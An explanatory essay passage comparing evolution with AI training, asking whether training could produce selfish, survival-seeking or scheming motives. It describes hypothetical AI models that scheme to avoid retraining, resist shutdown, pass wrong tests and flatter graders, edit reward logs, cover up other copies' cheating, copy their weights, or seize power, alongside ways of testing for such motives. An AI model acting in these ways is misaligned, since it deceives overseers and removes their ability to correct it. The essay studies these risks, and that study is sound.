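where *f* is the push towards better performance, *M* sets how far each push moves things, *b* covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Frank describes this as a way of dividing up change, not as a hypothesis about the world. Two processes can both fit the formula and still produce very different creatures.

### What an exact match requires

On average, a simple kind of selection does the same thing as gradient descent. In this process, a parent has two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation, and the fitter one is more likely to survive and become the next parent. Mutations that increase fitness therefore survive more often than those that reduce it, while changes that don't affect fitness cancel out over many generations. The proof that the average step follows the fitness gradient depends on six conditions, which natural populations only partly meet.

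| Condition | In nature |
|---|---|
| The same genes always have the same fitness | Fitness changes with the environment and with what other animals do |
| A genome is a fixed list of numbers that can take any value | DNA has four letters, and genomes grow and shrink |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some changes are much more likely than others |
| Mutations are extremely small | Most have small effects, but some have large ones |
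| One of two offspring replaces a single parent | Many individuals reproduce at once |
| Offspring inherit from one parent only | Many species mix genes through sex |

A large population that mixes its genes thoroughly can replace the last two conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, selection and gradient descent match only in their average direction. The noise in gradient descent comes mostly from which training examples happen to be in each batch, and it can change several weights in a coordinated way that random mutations do not.

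In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) starts from a large asexual population instead. He proves that adding the right amount of noise turns several standard kinds of gradient descent into faithful simulations of evolution. Adam, a widely used method, also needs a change to its momentum term. Grimmer, too, assumes that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are.

### When selection makes everybody worse off

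Without that assumption, selection can move a population downhill. Lande gives the example of a trait that helps animals win contests with each other. As the average rises, an individual of any given size faces stronger rivals and does worse. If *w* is an individual's fitness and E is the average over the population, the change becomes

Δ*m* = *V* [∂(log *W*)/∂*m* − E(∂*w*/∂*m*)/*W*].

Let the trait in the earlier case be antler size, and suppose stags with larger antlers than average win more mates, which adds *z* − *m* to a stag's log fitness. If all the stags had antlers of the same size, the best size would still be 1. But the new term adds a push of 1, so with a small variance the average changes by about *V*(2 − *m*) per generation. It passes 1 and stops at 2, where the population is as badly off as it was at 0. Lande notes that in some situations the average has no stopping point before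 extinction.

The same thing can happen with helping. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each would have five offspring if nobody helped. A helper gives up one offspring so that its partner can have three more. If *p* is the share of helpers, a helper has 4 + 3*p* offspring on average, a selfish animal has 5 + 3*p*, and the population average is 5 + 2*p*. Selfish animals always average one more offspring than helpers, but both types have fewer as selfish animals spread.

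| Generation | Helpers | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.80 |
| 10 | 68% | 6.36 |
| 20 | 29% | 5.57 |
| 30 | 5% | 5.10 |

A procedure that followed the average uphill would instead increase *p*, since the average rises by 2 for each unit of *p*. Selection depends on how each type does compared with its rivals, and a helper's rivals receive most of its help. By Hamilton's rule, helpers would spread if assortment were above one third.

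### Why a fixed score is different

When a developer trains one network on a fixed score, the network has no rivals, so making another network do worse would not improve its score. It is like the hens that Muir kept in single-bird cages, where a vicious hen had no other hens to peck.

There is still a kind of competition inside the network, between the things it might do. Biologists describe competition between types with the replicator equation, by which a type's share, *x*, grows at the rate

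*x*(*f* − *F*),

where *f* is the type's payoff and *F* is the average payoff. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), some standard learning rules follow this equation when their steps are very small, with *x* as the probability of choosing an action. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) also reports a formal link between the equation and a common form of reinforcement learning. The mathematics therefore can't settle whether training is more like evolution or more like learning within a lifetime.

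If each action has a fixed payoff, *F* rises at a rate equal to the variance of the payoffs, so it never falls. An action becomes more common only if its payoff is above average. Some developers have a model answer the same question several times and reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. One answer can't lower another's score, so although this resembles rivalry, it can't produce anything like the decline of the helpers.

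### When training brings rivalry back

Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can restore rivalry even with only one network. Suppose a network plays both sides of the helping game and helps with probability *x*₁ on one side and *x*₂ on the other. Leaving out the five offspring everyone has, the first player's payoff is 3*x*₂ − *x*₁. If the developer scores each player on its own payoff, the slope for *x*₁ is −1, and training makes helping rarer on both sides. If the developer scores both players on the sum of their payoffs, the slope is 3 − 1 = 2, and training makes helping more common.

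Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found this pattern in language models. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the player with the winning hand always got all the coins, the players would average 50 points each. If both always asked for all ten, each would get five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

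Models that trained on their own payoffs ended up at 27.5 points. They reported their hands truthfully to each other and then proposed taking all the coins. Training on summed payoffs, which resembles Muir's selection of whole cages, produced cooperators that averaged 49.9 points with each other. Against the greedy models, these cooperators got 17.5 points while the greedy models got 50.6.

Models trained against rivals don't always become greedy. Piche and colleagues also used a training method that takes account of how the other player learns. Most of the models cooperated with each other and retaliated against greedy opponents, though two of the eight runs produced greedy models. When the researchers trained a new model on its own payoff against one of the retaliating models, it learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned it a higher payoff.

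A model can also learn to be greedy when its opponent isn't learning. In another experiment, a model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model whose weights stayed fixed, and learned to take advantage of it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Because the opponent was fixed, the model was training on a fixed score, but that score rewarded gains at another player's expense. A developer who trained a model to negotiate for its owner might get similar behaviour without self-play. In both experiments, the model could earn reward only through coins, so the results give no reason to expect a wish to survive.

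Competition for an audience is a less clear case. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between two versions by the same model, and training reinforced the winner. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 percent, although it was instructed to be truthful. The second model's rate fell, but all the other harmful behaviours they measured became more common in both models. The versions competed, but neither could make the other less persuasive. The problem came from rewarding persuasion, and any score based on the audience's approval would also reward it.

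Developers already use self-play with language models. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several methods on games, including one where players try to trick each other into saying a secret word. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average payoff can't fall, but a model still learns to do well by making its opponent do badly.

A developer can also start several training runs and keep the best one. This is selection in the ordinary sense, and in population-based training it happens repeatedly, as weaker runs copy the weights of stronger ones. But if each run works on its own copy of the tasks, none can affect another's score. A run could gain from harming another only if they shared something, such as a game, a market or a limited supply of computing power.

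### Other differences that affect goals

An animal's number of offspring reflects all its genes together, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight. Trial and error could hardly match this in a large network, since a random change to a million weights has on average only about 0.08 percent of its length along the steepest direction. This precision makes a survival drive that lowers the score less likely to last, but it does not remove one that doesn't lower the score.

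Reinforcement learning assigns credit less precisely. El and Zou point out that a single reward usually applies to everything the model wrote, including the parts that didn't help. If a model happened to think about its own future while solving a problem, training would slightly strengthen that habit along with the useful steps. Over many problems the effect should mostly average out, unless such thoughts tend to accompany success.

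AI training involves no sexual reproduction, which makes anything like family loyalty less likely. Siblings share only some of their genes, so a gene for helping siblings can spread by displacing its alternatives. Copies of a network share every weight, so there are no alternatives to displace. However, if a developer scored a team of copies on their joint results, training would favour helping whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, as Hamilton's rule implies for identical twins. The copies might then learn to cooperate very closely, out of concern for each other or for the task.

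Gradient descent can change weights by any amount, while a mutation either happens or doesn't. Gradient descent can therefore gradually strengthen a slight tendency, but it has no gradient to follow towards a motive that helps only once it is complete. A lucky mutation might occasionally produce such a motive in one jump. In a network that starts from random weights, the missing gradient makes complicated motives, such as behaving well now to gain power later, less likely to develop. This obstacle matters less in a language model, which has already learned from human writing how people with such motives behave.

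Developers also pool the results of many episodes in each update. An animal that escapes a predator can pass its genes to its offspring. A copy of a network that does well in an episode has no descendants of its own, because the update changes the weights for every copy. It therefore gains nothing by outliving other copies, and training has no counterpart to a lineage that spreads because its members avoided death. This is a strong reason not to expect ordinary training to produce survival drives the way evolution did in animals. Pooling doesn't prevent greed in general, since Piche and colleagues' greedy models also learned from pooled updates.

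### Whether parts of a network could be selfish

Genes in the same body usually benefit from the same things, because they all depend on the animal's reproduction. But each animal's combination of genes is temporary, and LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* explains that this can lead to conflicts between genes that lower the animal's fitness. In mice, for example, a cluster of genes called the *t* haplotype disables or kills sperm that lack it. Suppose such a gene gets into 90 percent of a male's working sperm instead of 50 percent, but reduces his offspring from ten to eight. On average, 7.2 of the eight will carry it, compared with five of the original ten, so the gene can spread even though males that carry it have fewer offspring.

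Biologists call these selfish genetic elements. Sex gives them their opportunity, but it also limits them, because it keeps separating genes that work together against the rest. The *t* haplotype avoids this with reversed stretches of chromosome that hold its genes together. Gradient descent doesn't shuffle weights in this way, so an alliance between weights could last for a whole training run. (Some developers randomly switch off units during training, which makes it harder for any part of a network to rely on particular partners.)

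A weight, however, cannot leave more copies of itself than its neighbours do. If part of a network lowers the score, gradient descent weakens it. Such a part could persist only if every small change to it made the score worse. For example, if a network's arithmetic worked only while an unwanted goal was intact, gradient descent might leave that goal in place. But nothing in gradient descent would favour this arrangement over arithmetic that worked by itself. With so many weights, some small change would probably also weaken the goal without harming the arithmetic.

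There is little evidence of selfish parts in neural networks, and no well-known case. The closest case comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It discovered rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. One rule raised its own score by listing itself as the discoverer of other rules. Each rule had its own score, as each gene has its own frequency, whereas the weights of a neural network all depend on one score for the whole network. A whole model might behave strategically to keep training from changing its goals, but it would need to have those goals already.

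Selfish parts of a network would be more plausible if developers copied the parts separately. Piche and colleagues stored their agents as small add-ons to a shared model. If companies traded such add-ons and combined several in one system, an add-on could become popular by making the others perform badly, much as the *t* haplotype spreads by disabling other sperm.

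## Whether training rewards what pays off after the episode

An animal that dies has no more offspring, so selection works against whatever got it killed. The end of a training episode need not bring a model any penalty. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program learning to play Craftax, a computer game about surviving in the wild. In each episode the program has one goal and at most 4,096 steps to reach it. As soon as it succeeds, the episode ends and the game restarts, resetting the character's health, belongings and location. Only the changes to the program itself carry over.

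A character that starves before reaching its goal earns nothing, so this training favours staying alive until then. But training rewards reaching the goal even though doing so ends the character's existence. A program that delayed reaching the goal to keep playing would gain nothing and might run out of steps. Other AI systems are in the same position only if nothing that happens after an episode can affect their later updates, and developers can easily be wrong about that.

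### Two meanings of "episode"

Developers usually use "episode" for a natural unit of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode". The period that matters for a model's goals is the one whose results can affect its updates, which he calls the "incentivized episode". The two are often the same, because developers tend to give the reward when a game ends and then start a new one, but they can differ.

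For example, a model that learns to predict text gets a score for each word, but Carlsmith points out that training also rewards it for preparing for later words. In the usual design, later predictions can draw on calculations that the network made at earlier words. Treating each word as a separate episode would therefore miss some of what training rewards.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. If a model writes a program and then receives a separate reward for disclosing whether it cheated, the program and the disclosure belong to different episodes, even if both are in one conversation. An episode can also last longer than the task. If a developer scores an hour's work straight away, but corrects the score six months later and trains the model on the correction, the incentivized episode lasts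 six months.

Developers can also choose how much credit an action gets for what follows it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the action at time *t* receives credit for

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …,

where each *r* is a reward and γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a method that instead credits every step with the whole episode's total. The researchers used it to train a small language model to play the computer game Snake, where a turn that earns nothing by itself may lead to food ten moves later.

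### Taking a reward or passing it on

Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Always giving averages about 10 a day and always taking averages 1, but training over many days won't necessarily teach the agent to give.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with very simple programs and smaller rewards. In each round, a program can cooperate with its future self or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1.

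| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A program earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The experiment tested whether programs trained only on their immediate reward would still learn to cooperate.

One of their training methods was REINFORCE, a simple kind of policy gradient, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earn. They set γ to 0. The program had a single weight, which determined its probability of defecting, *d*, and it could not see what it had done last time. On average, each update changes this weight in proportion to

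*d*(1 − *d*)(*R*<sub>D</sub> − *R*<sub>C</sub>),

where *R*<sub>D</sub> and *R*<sub>C</sub> are the rewards for defecting and cooperating. If the program cooperated last time, the difference between them is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If it defected, the difference is −0.5 − (−1), which is also 0.5. The update therefore favours defecting either way, and the programs learned to defect even though this left them worse off. If the update also gave weight γ to the next reward, cooperating would gain γ and cost 0.5, so training would favour it whenever γ was above 0.5.

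Carlsmith still has a doubt about his own version, because many training methods strengthen an action when it earns more than expected. An agent that starts the day with a gift of 10 will do much better than expected whatever it does, so training may strengthen giving on those days.

To see whether this matters, suppose the agent gives half the time, so that gifts arrive on half of all days and the average reward is 5.5. On a day with a gift, giving earns 10, which is 4.5 above average, and taking earns 11, which is 5.5 above. On a day without one, giving earns 0, which is 5.5 below average, and taking earns 1, which is 4.5 below. Training therefore strengthens giving on days with a gift but weakens it by more on days without one. Across both kinds of day, taking earns 0.5 more than the average reward and giving earns 0.5 less. The gifts don't affect this comparison because they arrive just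 as often before the agent takes as before it gives.

### Methods that reward cooperation with the future by accident

With other training methods, a program's present choice is no longer independent of its past behaviour. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which the program keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It usually picks the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random. They again made the program ignore future rewards.

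Such a program cooperates mostly during stretches of cooperation, when cooperating earns 0, and defects mostly during stretches of defection, when defecting earns −0.5. The averages therefore partly measure the results of each habit rather than of a single choice, and habitual cooperation earns more. In 10 of 30 runs, the program ended up cooperating most of the time, with both averages at about −0.07, and in the other 20 it learned always to defect. It never learned to cooperate unless the researchers gave it a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated.

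Population-based training had a stronger effect. The programs still ignored future rewards, but at regular intervals the training process copied the weights of the top 20 percent, ranked by latest reward, into the bottom 20 percent. When the population was large and the intervals were short, the programs often learned to cooperate. A habitual cooperator has a latest reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for a habitual defector, so its weights are more likely to be copied. Similarly, a squirrel that buries nuts does well because it is usually the one that eats them in winter.

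The researchers largely prevented this by moving the programs between copies of the game after each round, so that each program's cooperation benefited whichever program played that copy next. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without population selection, although small populations with the shortest intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

They also simulated a news service whose software earns a score for predicting which articles people will click on. Showing a reader an article makes them more interested in its subject, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often, so the software can improve its score by making its readers more predictable. When the researchers added population selection, the software's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. This extra change appeared only in programs that predicted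 more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. Moving the programs around did not help here.

A company that runs several versions of an AI system and keeps whichever performs best over a month applies a slow form of the same selection. Carlsmith expects such outer layers of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent, which seems right when a company chooses only a few times a year. Population-based training selects among versions many times within one run, so it could matter more.

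### Related tests on language models

These programs were tiny compared with today's language models. A direct test on a language model would let it lower its score on one task to raise its score on the next, and check whether training made such sacrifices more common. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) used a similar game, but the model played against another player instead of its own future self. Training rewarded the model for its own payoff against a cooperative opponent. It learned to defect, and then made more selfish choices in other tasks, such as dividing money with somebody else. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would accept a lower score in one episode to raise its score in a later one.

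Other researchers have asked language models to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats the value of each option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. Somebody with steady preferences should wait less often as the delay grows and more often as the extra reward grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow this pattern, so their answers don't identify a delay beyond which they ignore rewards. The choices were also between sums of money, so they provide little evidence about what training rewards.

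*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether models do what they believe their graders want. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same project, explains that the results can't show whether a model wants to please its graders as an end in itself or for some later purpose. It suggests changing what a model believes about the graders' power over its long-term goals. A model that tries to please graders only when it believes they have such power probably has a later purpose.

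### What the score leaves open

Scoring a model only on what happens during an episode doesn't penalise it for having goals that extend beyond the episode. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur for other reasons. For example, Carlsmith's coin-collecting model can score equally well whether its goal is to get coins within its ten-minute episode or over all time.

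The two goals lead to different behavior only if the model can give up coins now to get more later. Suppose it could spend the ten minutes building a machine that will produce a thousand coins tomorrow. A model with the goal of coins for all time would build the machine and score nothing, and gradient descent would weaken that goal. Carlsmith suggests that developers offer such choices during training. He expects this to work best before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with the long-term goal might collect coins as usual to keep training from changing its goal.

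The same reasoning applies to a wish to survive. A model that would like to keep running after its task is done scores as well as an indifferent one, unless the wish affects how it does the task. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation. If conversations end without loss of reward, this concern probably comes from the human writing that the model learned from, or from efforts to give it a character. Training on a score that ignored what happened after the conversation would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the concern.

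Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect goals that outlast the episode. A model trained on mathematics may learn the goal of solving the problem it is given, which has no time limit unless something in training adds one. The model may also learn to measure time in its own units. If it always has 100 clicks to finish a task, it may learn to care about what it can achieve in 100 clicks, which could take a minute or a month depending on how fast it works. However, a model tends to get less reward when it acts on goals that outlast the episode. If it had five minutes to solve a problem and spent them writing a letter urging humanity to solve it within a century, it would get no reward.

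A model's abilities can extend past the limits of its training, whether or not its goals do. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) reports that two language models trained with at most three turns per programming problem kept improving beyond three turns in tests. A model that keeps working on a problem for longer doesn't necessarily care about anything further in the future, but whatever it does care about can affect its behaviour for longer.

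Humans are the clearest example of goals that extend further into the future than what selection favored. Some people care about effects a trillion years away. Carlsmith's explanation is that selection gave humans a tangle of desires and habits, and that some people, on reflection, decided that what they really valued had no time limit. He doubts that this tells us much about what to expect from AI, because many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose to focus on the near future. He also worries that AI safety researchers may overestimate how natural such concern is, because it is common among them.

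The human case also shows that a goal can reach far into the future without being about oneself. People who work to prevent human extinction in the distant future don't expect to be there. Others want to be famous forever, which is just as long-term a goal but is about themselves. So the fact that a goal extends past the episode is no evidence that it is selfish.

### Longer tasks, memory and learning during deployment

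When episodes are longer, training can respond to later consequences. It favours an agent that keeps its online shop in operation until the end of a month-long episode, but not beyond. Carlsmith suspects that long episodes also make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because they teach a model to think about distant consequences. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of this. It proves that an agent that considers only immediate results can do well without any model of how its surroundings work, but that one that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned such a model. An agent can hardly have goals about next month without some idea of what will happen then, though it could have that idea without caring about it.

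Some developers will want their models to pursue long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to increase next year's profits can't wait a year for each reward, so it may reward whatever a manager thinks will help. The model might learn to pursue next year's profits or the manager's approval. Carlsmith adds that even a harmless chatbot should refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

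A method called MONA uses human foresight for a different purpose. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, explains that it trains each action separately on a person's judgment of whether the action is generally good. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, easy tests could earn it more reward later. With MONA, the tests get no credit for the program's later success, so the model gains from easy tests only if the person approves of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried the method on a programming task of this kind, loan applications and a simple grid-based game.

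Persistent memory lets one episode help the next, but it doesn't by itself make training reward that help. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to write a note that will save its next run 10 points. If each run is credited only for its own points, training discourages writing the note, as in Carlsmith's game. That changes if the runs share a reward. It also changes if a company runs a hundred agents, each with its own notes, and regularly replaces the worst notes with copies of the best. Notes that kept an agent in operation might then spread, much as cooperation did in Krueger and colleagues' populations.

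Memory can also spread goals without training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers a case in which one copy of a model adopts an ambitious long-term goal while working and passes it to other copies through shared notes, so the goal would need to arise only once.

Contact between episodes can also make training work against longer-term goals. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* discusses copies of a model that work on the same software, each rewarded for its own part. A copy that stops to help another loses time and therefore reward. A copy whose job is to report cheating will score worse if it covers up a trick so that later copies can keep using it. According to the post, such contact is mostly absent from current training but is likely to become more common. The post tentatively gives a 55 percent chance that near-future models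 that want reward for its own sake will care only about the current episode, and a 45 percent chance that they will also care about later ones.

If a model keeps learning during deployment, being switched off could carry a penalty, as death does for animals. Suppose a hundred copies of a model each run a shop for a year, earning one point a day, and updates credit each decision with all the points that follow it. A decision that leads the owner to switch a copy off on day 10 earns 355 fewer points than one that keeps it running all year. Training on the pooled results would make decisions that lead to shutdown rarer, whether the model came to value survival for its own sake or only as a way to earn points. Redwood Research adds that if a whole deployment counts as one episode, seizing power becomes a more plausible way to get a high reward, because the model has enough time to do it. Developers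 could remove the penalty for being switched off by crediting a copy they stop on day 10 with the 355 points it would otherwise have earned. They would have to estimate those points accurately, since a model that got too many would gain by being switched off.

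## Which motives get themselves selected when several score equally well

Carlsmith's coin-collecting model scores equally well whether it wants coins within the episode or coins for all time, and many other motives can tie in the same way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay from Redwood Research, offers a method for working out which motives can reach the top score. It starts from the principle that training strengthens patterns of thought if they lead to behaviour that gets them strengthened.

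### How a coding agent's motives gain influence

The essay's main example is an agent that writes programs. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a grader, another AI model that judges the work. The agent's actions determine both parts of the reward. The larger the reward, the more training strengthens the patterns of thought behind those actions. These patterns then have more influence on what the agent does after its release, which has further consequences. For example, an agent that wants paperclips could use that influence to get more of them made.

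A pattern of thought can be as small as a habit of closing every bracket. The essay calls a pattern a motive if it favours whatever actions the agent expects to lead to some result. It uses the word only to predict behaviour and doesn't assume that the network stores a goal. The test of whether training favours a motive is whether pursuing its result would also raise the reward.

Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of which can be passed only with a wrong answer. A grader adds up to five points, one of them for sounding more confident than the work deserves. An agent that wants only correct, honest work gets 9 + 4 = 13. An agent that wants the tests to pass, right or wrong, gets 14, and one that also wants to impress the grader gets 15. Training therefore works against the motive the developer wanted.

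For some motives, whether training strengthens them depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants large numbers in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will do that instead of working, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, it has to earn large rewards to get large numbers, so training will strengthen the motive.

### Three families of top scorers

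The essay describes three families of motives that can reach the top score. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that directly causes selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that it would help bring about by having influence after release. The third family is mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the grader when there is a grader. The table divides fitness-seekers into two types and shows what each would do if developers offered it a high reward for behaving badly.

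| Type | What it wants | Kind of goal | Offered reward for bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward in this episode | Self-regarding | Accepts |
| Influence-seeker | To keep influencing what the AI does after release | Self-regarding | Refuses |
| Schemer | A later result, such as more paperclips or its own survival | Paperclips are impersonal, its own survival is self-regarding | Usually refuses |
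| Mixture | Particular results in particular situations | Often impersonal, such as "that the tests pass" | Depends on the mixture |

Training could therefore produce self-regarding goals, but a reward-seeker's selfishness differs from an animal's. A reward-seeker has no motive to keep existing once it has its reward. It also has no loyalty to other copies of itself, and Redwood Research expects that a reward-seeking copy assigned to monitor another would report the other's misbehaviour to earn reward.

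An influence-seeker comes closer to having a self-preservation drive, although it wants to preserve a way of thinking rather than any particular running copy. Influence-seeking copies also have a reason to protect each other, because a developer that catches one misbehaving may withdraw them all. They do worse when their neighbours come to harm, as did the quail that shared cages with their relatives.

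Some fitness-seekers could be even more selfish than a reward-seeker. A model might care only about the credit that training gives to its current action. If each episode ends with a single reward that counts fully for every action, this model behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. But it would have more trouble seizing power, since one action would hardly be enough and at each later action it would care only about the credit for that action. Another model might want its attempt at a task to score higher than other attempts at the same task. When training reinforces the attempts that beat a group's average, this model would gain by sabotaging the other attempts, if it had access to them.

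In practice, the families may not tie. A schemer might give up some influence to copy its weights to another computer, or mistake a trap for a real chance to escape and lose its goal in the retraining that follows. Mixtures do badly on unfamiliar tasks. If a developer adds legal summaries, scored by a new kind of grader, to an agent's training, a mixture has no motive suited to them, whereas a reward-seeker will immediately try to work out what the grader rewards. Each such addition favours the more general motive. But if a developer uses only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

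### Offering reward for bad behaviour

Developers can separate reward-seekers from influence-seekers with what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". For example, they might give a model control of its own reward in an isolated system and tell it truthfully that it may set the reward as high as it likes. A reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, so it will accept even if it knows that its developers will then try to remove this tendency. An influence-seeker will refuse to avoid being retrained. Most schemers will also refuse, and a model with the motives its developers intended should too. Accepting is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but refusing does little to rule one out.

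The test also fails if the model doesn't believe the offer. Developers could build a reputation for keeping their word. If they instead train models to refuse such offers, the models may learn only that the offers are tricks.

Suppose a developer has 100 trained models, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 20 are influence-seekers or schemers, and 20 are as intended. If the test catches 54 of the reward-seekers and the developer discards them, 46 remain. The share of intended models rises from 20 to 43 percent, but so does the combined share of influence-seekers and schemers. The outcome could be worse if the developer instead kept training the 54 until they passed, since some might become influence-seekers. Redwood Research thinks a company in a race would be tempted to do this, and that repeated attempts to train away visible problems could leave the motives that are hardest to detect.

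### Humans after much longer selection

Carlsmith uses human evolution to ask which family of motives training is likely to reach. He imagines natural selection acting on humans for vastly longer while technology stays at its present level. Most people might come to want fitness itself, meaning the spread of their own genes, or something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without caring about genes. Or they might have quite different long-term goals and spread their genes only to gain power for those goals, as a schemer plays along with training.

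People are currently closest to wanting something near fitness, though most could easily have more children than they do. They already care about children and thriving families, so wanting many more children seems a fairly small change. But Carlsmith thinks the step from wanting to help people nearby to wanting to help people everywhere and forever is also small, and that many other modest values could expand in the same way. He finds it plausible that groups with long-term ideologies would eventually win, and suggests that some of the groups with the most children already seem to have such ideologies.

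Carlsmith makes no firm prediction and thinks the comparison is loose, partly because evolution doesn't adjust brains directly. Ideas also spread between unrelated people, and human evolution has no clear counterpart to a model's chance of escaping its training. To bring the two cases closer, he suggests imagining that evolution selected whole brains that could already understand what fitness was.

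Groups with an ideology would also need their children to keep it. If each couple has four children but half the children leave, the group doesn't grow. A schemer has a similar problem if later training updates change its goal.

Wanting to spread one's genes and wanting many children are both self-regarding goals, but a couple who had ten children to build a movement against malaria would have an impersonal goal. Selection can favor any of these motives, because each leads people to have many children. Much longer selection would therefore make people act as though they cared most about their own descendants, though that might not be their final aim.

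### What decides between equal scorers

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares its predictions to Bayesian reasoning, in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on how likely it was to begin with and how well it fits the evidence. Similarly, the probability that a model ends up with a motive depends on how easily the motive arises and how well it scores. A model can still end up with a motive that scores slightly below the maximum if that motive was common at the start and training selects only weakly for higher scores.

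Pretraining largely determines how a model behaves when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain ways of cheating that would have raised their scores. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows, in a simplified version of training, that the strategies a model tries early can determine which one it ends up with. The motives that developers intend may also have an advantage, because developers can describe them clearly to the model. According to the essay, the influence of pretraining will probably decline as developers do more reinforcement learning.

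The variety of tasks also matters. *Physics of RL* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. As a rough illustration, suppose a model thinks about reward in one attempt out of 1,000 and uses a trick suited to the particular task in one out of ten. With one kind of task, training has 100 times as many chances to strengthen the trick as to strengthen thinking about reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own trick, training has ten times as many chances to strengthen thinking about reward as to strengthen any single trick. If thinking about reward were ten times rarer, the same advantage would require ten times as many kinds of task.

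Schemers might have an advantage in simplicity, because many goals can lead to scheming and training could settle on one that takes very few weights to represent. Carlsmith estimates the possible saving by assuming that at most 1 percent of a network's trillion weights represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights on average, or 0.0001 percent of the network. The real saving would be smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty.

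But schemers are slower, because they have to work out that playing along serves their goal. Carlsmith supposes that this takes ten steps of calculation out of a possible 10,000. That 0.1 percent is a thousand times the largest saving from simplicity, so he thinks the comparison counts against schemers. He admits the calculation is hazy. A model that writes out long reasoning, or keeps notes from earlier tasks, could devote a much smaller share of its effort to working this out, although it would still have to watch for a chance to stop playing along.

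A schemer could also turn into a fitness-seeker. A schemer pursues reward only as long as it judges that this serves its long-term goal. If the two never conflict during training, this condition never changes the model's behavior, and Redwood Research suggests that it might fade away, leaving a model that pursues reward or influence for its own sake. Sober and Wilson similarly argue that a direct desire for a child's welfare is more reliable than a desire that depends on further reasoning.

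### Counting possible goals

One argument for expecting schemers is that many more goals lead to scheming than to scoring well without it. A model that scores well without scheming needs a goal closely tied to the score, but a schemer could want almost anything on a large enough scale, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. If training selected at random from all the goals that lead to top scores, it would therefore probably select a schemer's.

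Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training doesn't choose at random. Even if there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemer goals for every other goal, a process that halved that ratio at each step would even out the numbers in 100 steps, and a large training run may have more than a million. He finds a vaguer version more persuasive. Since so many goals would lead to scheming, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to expect training to avoid it.

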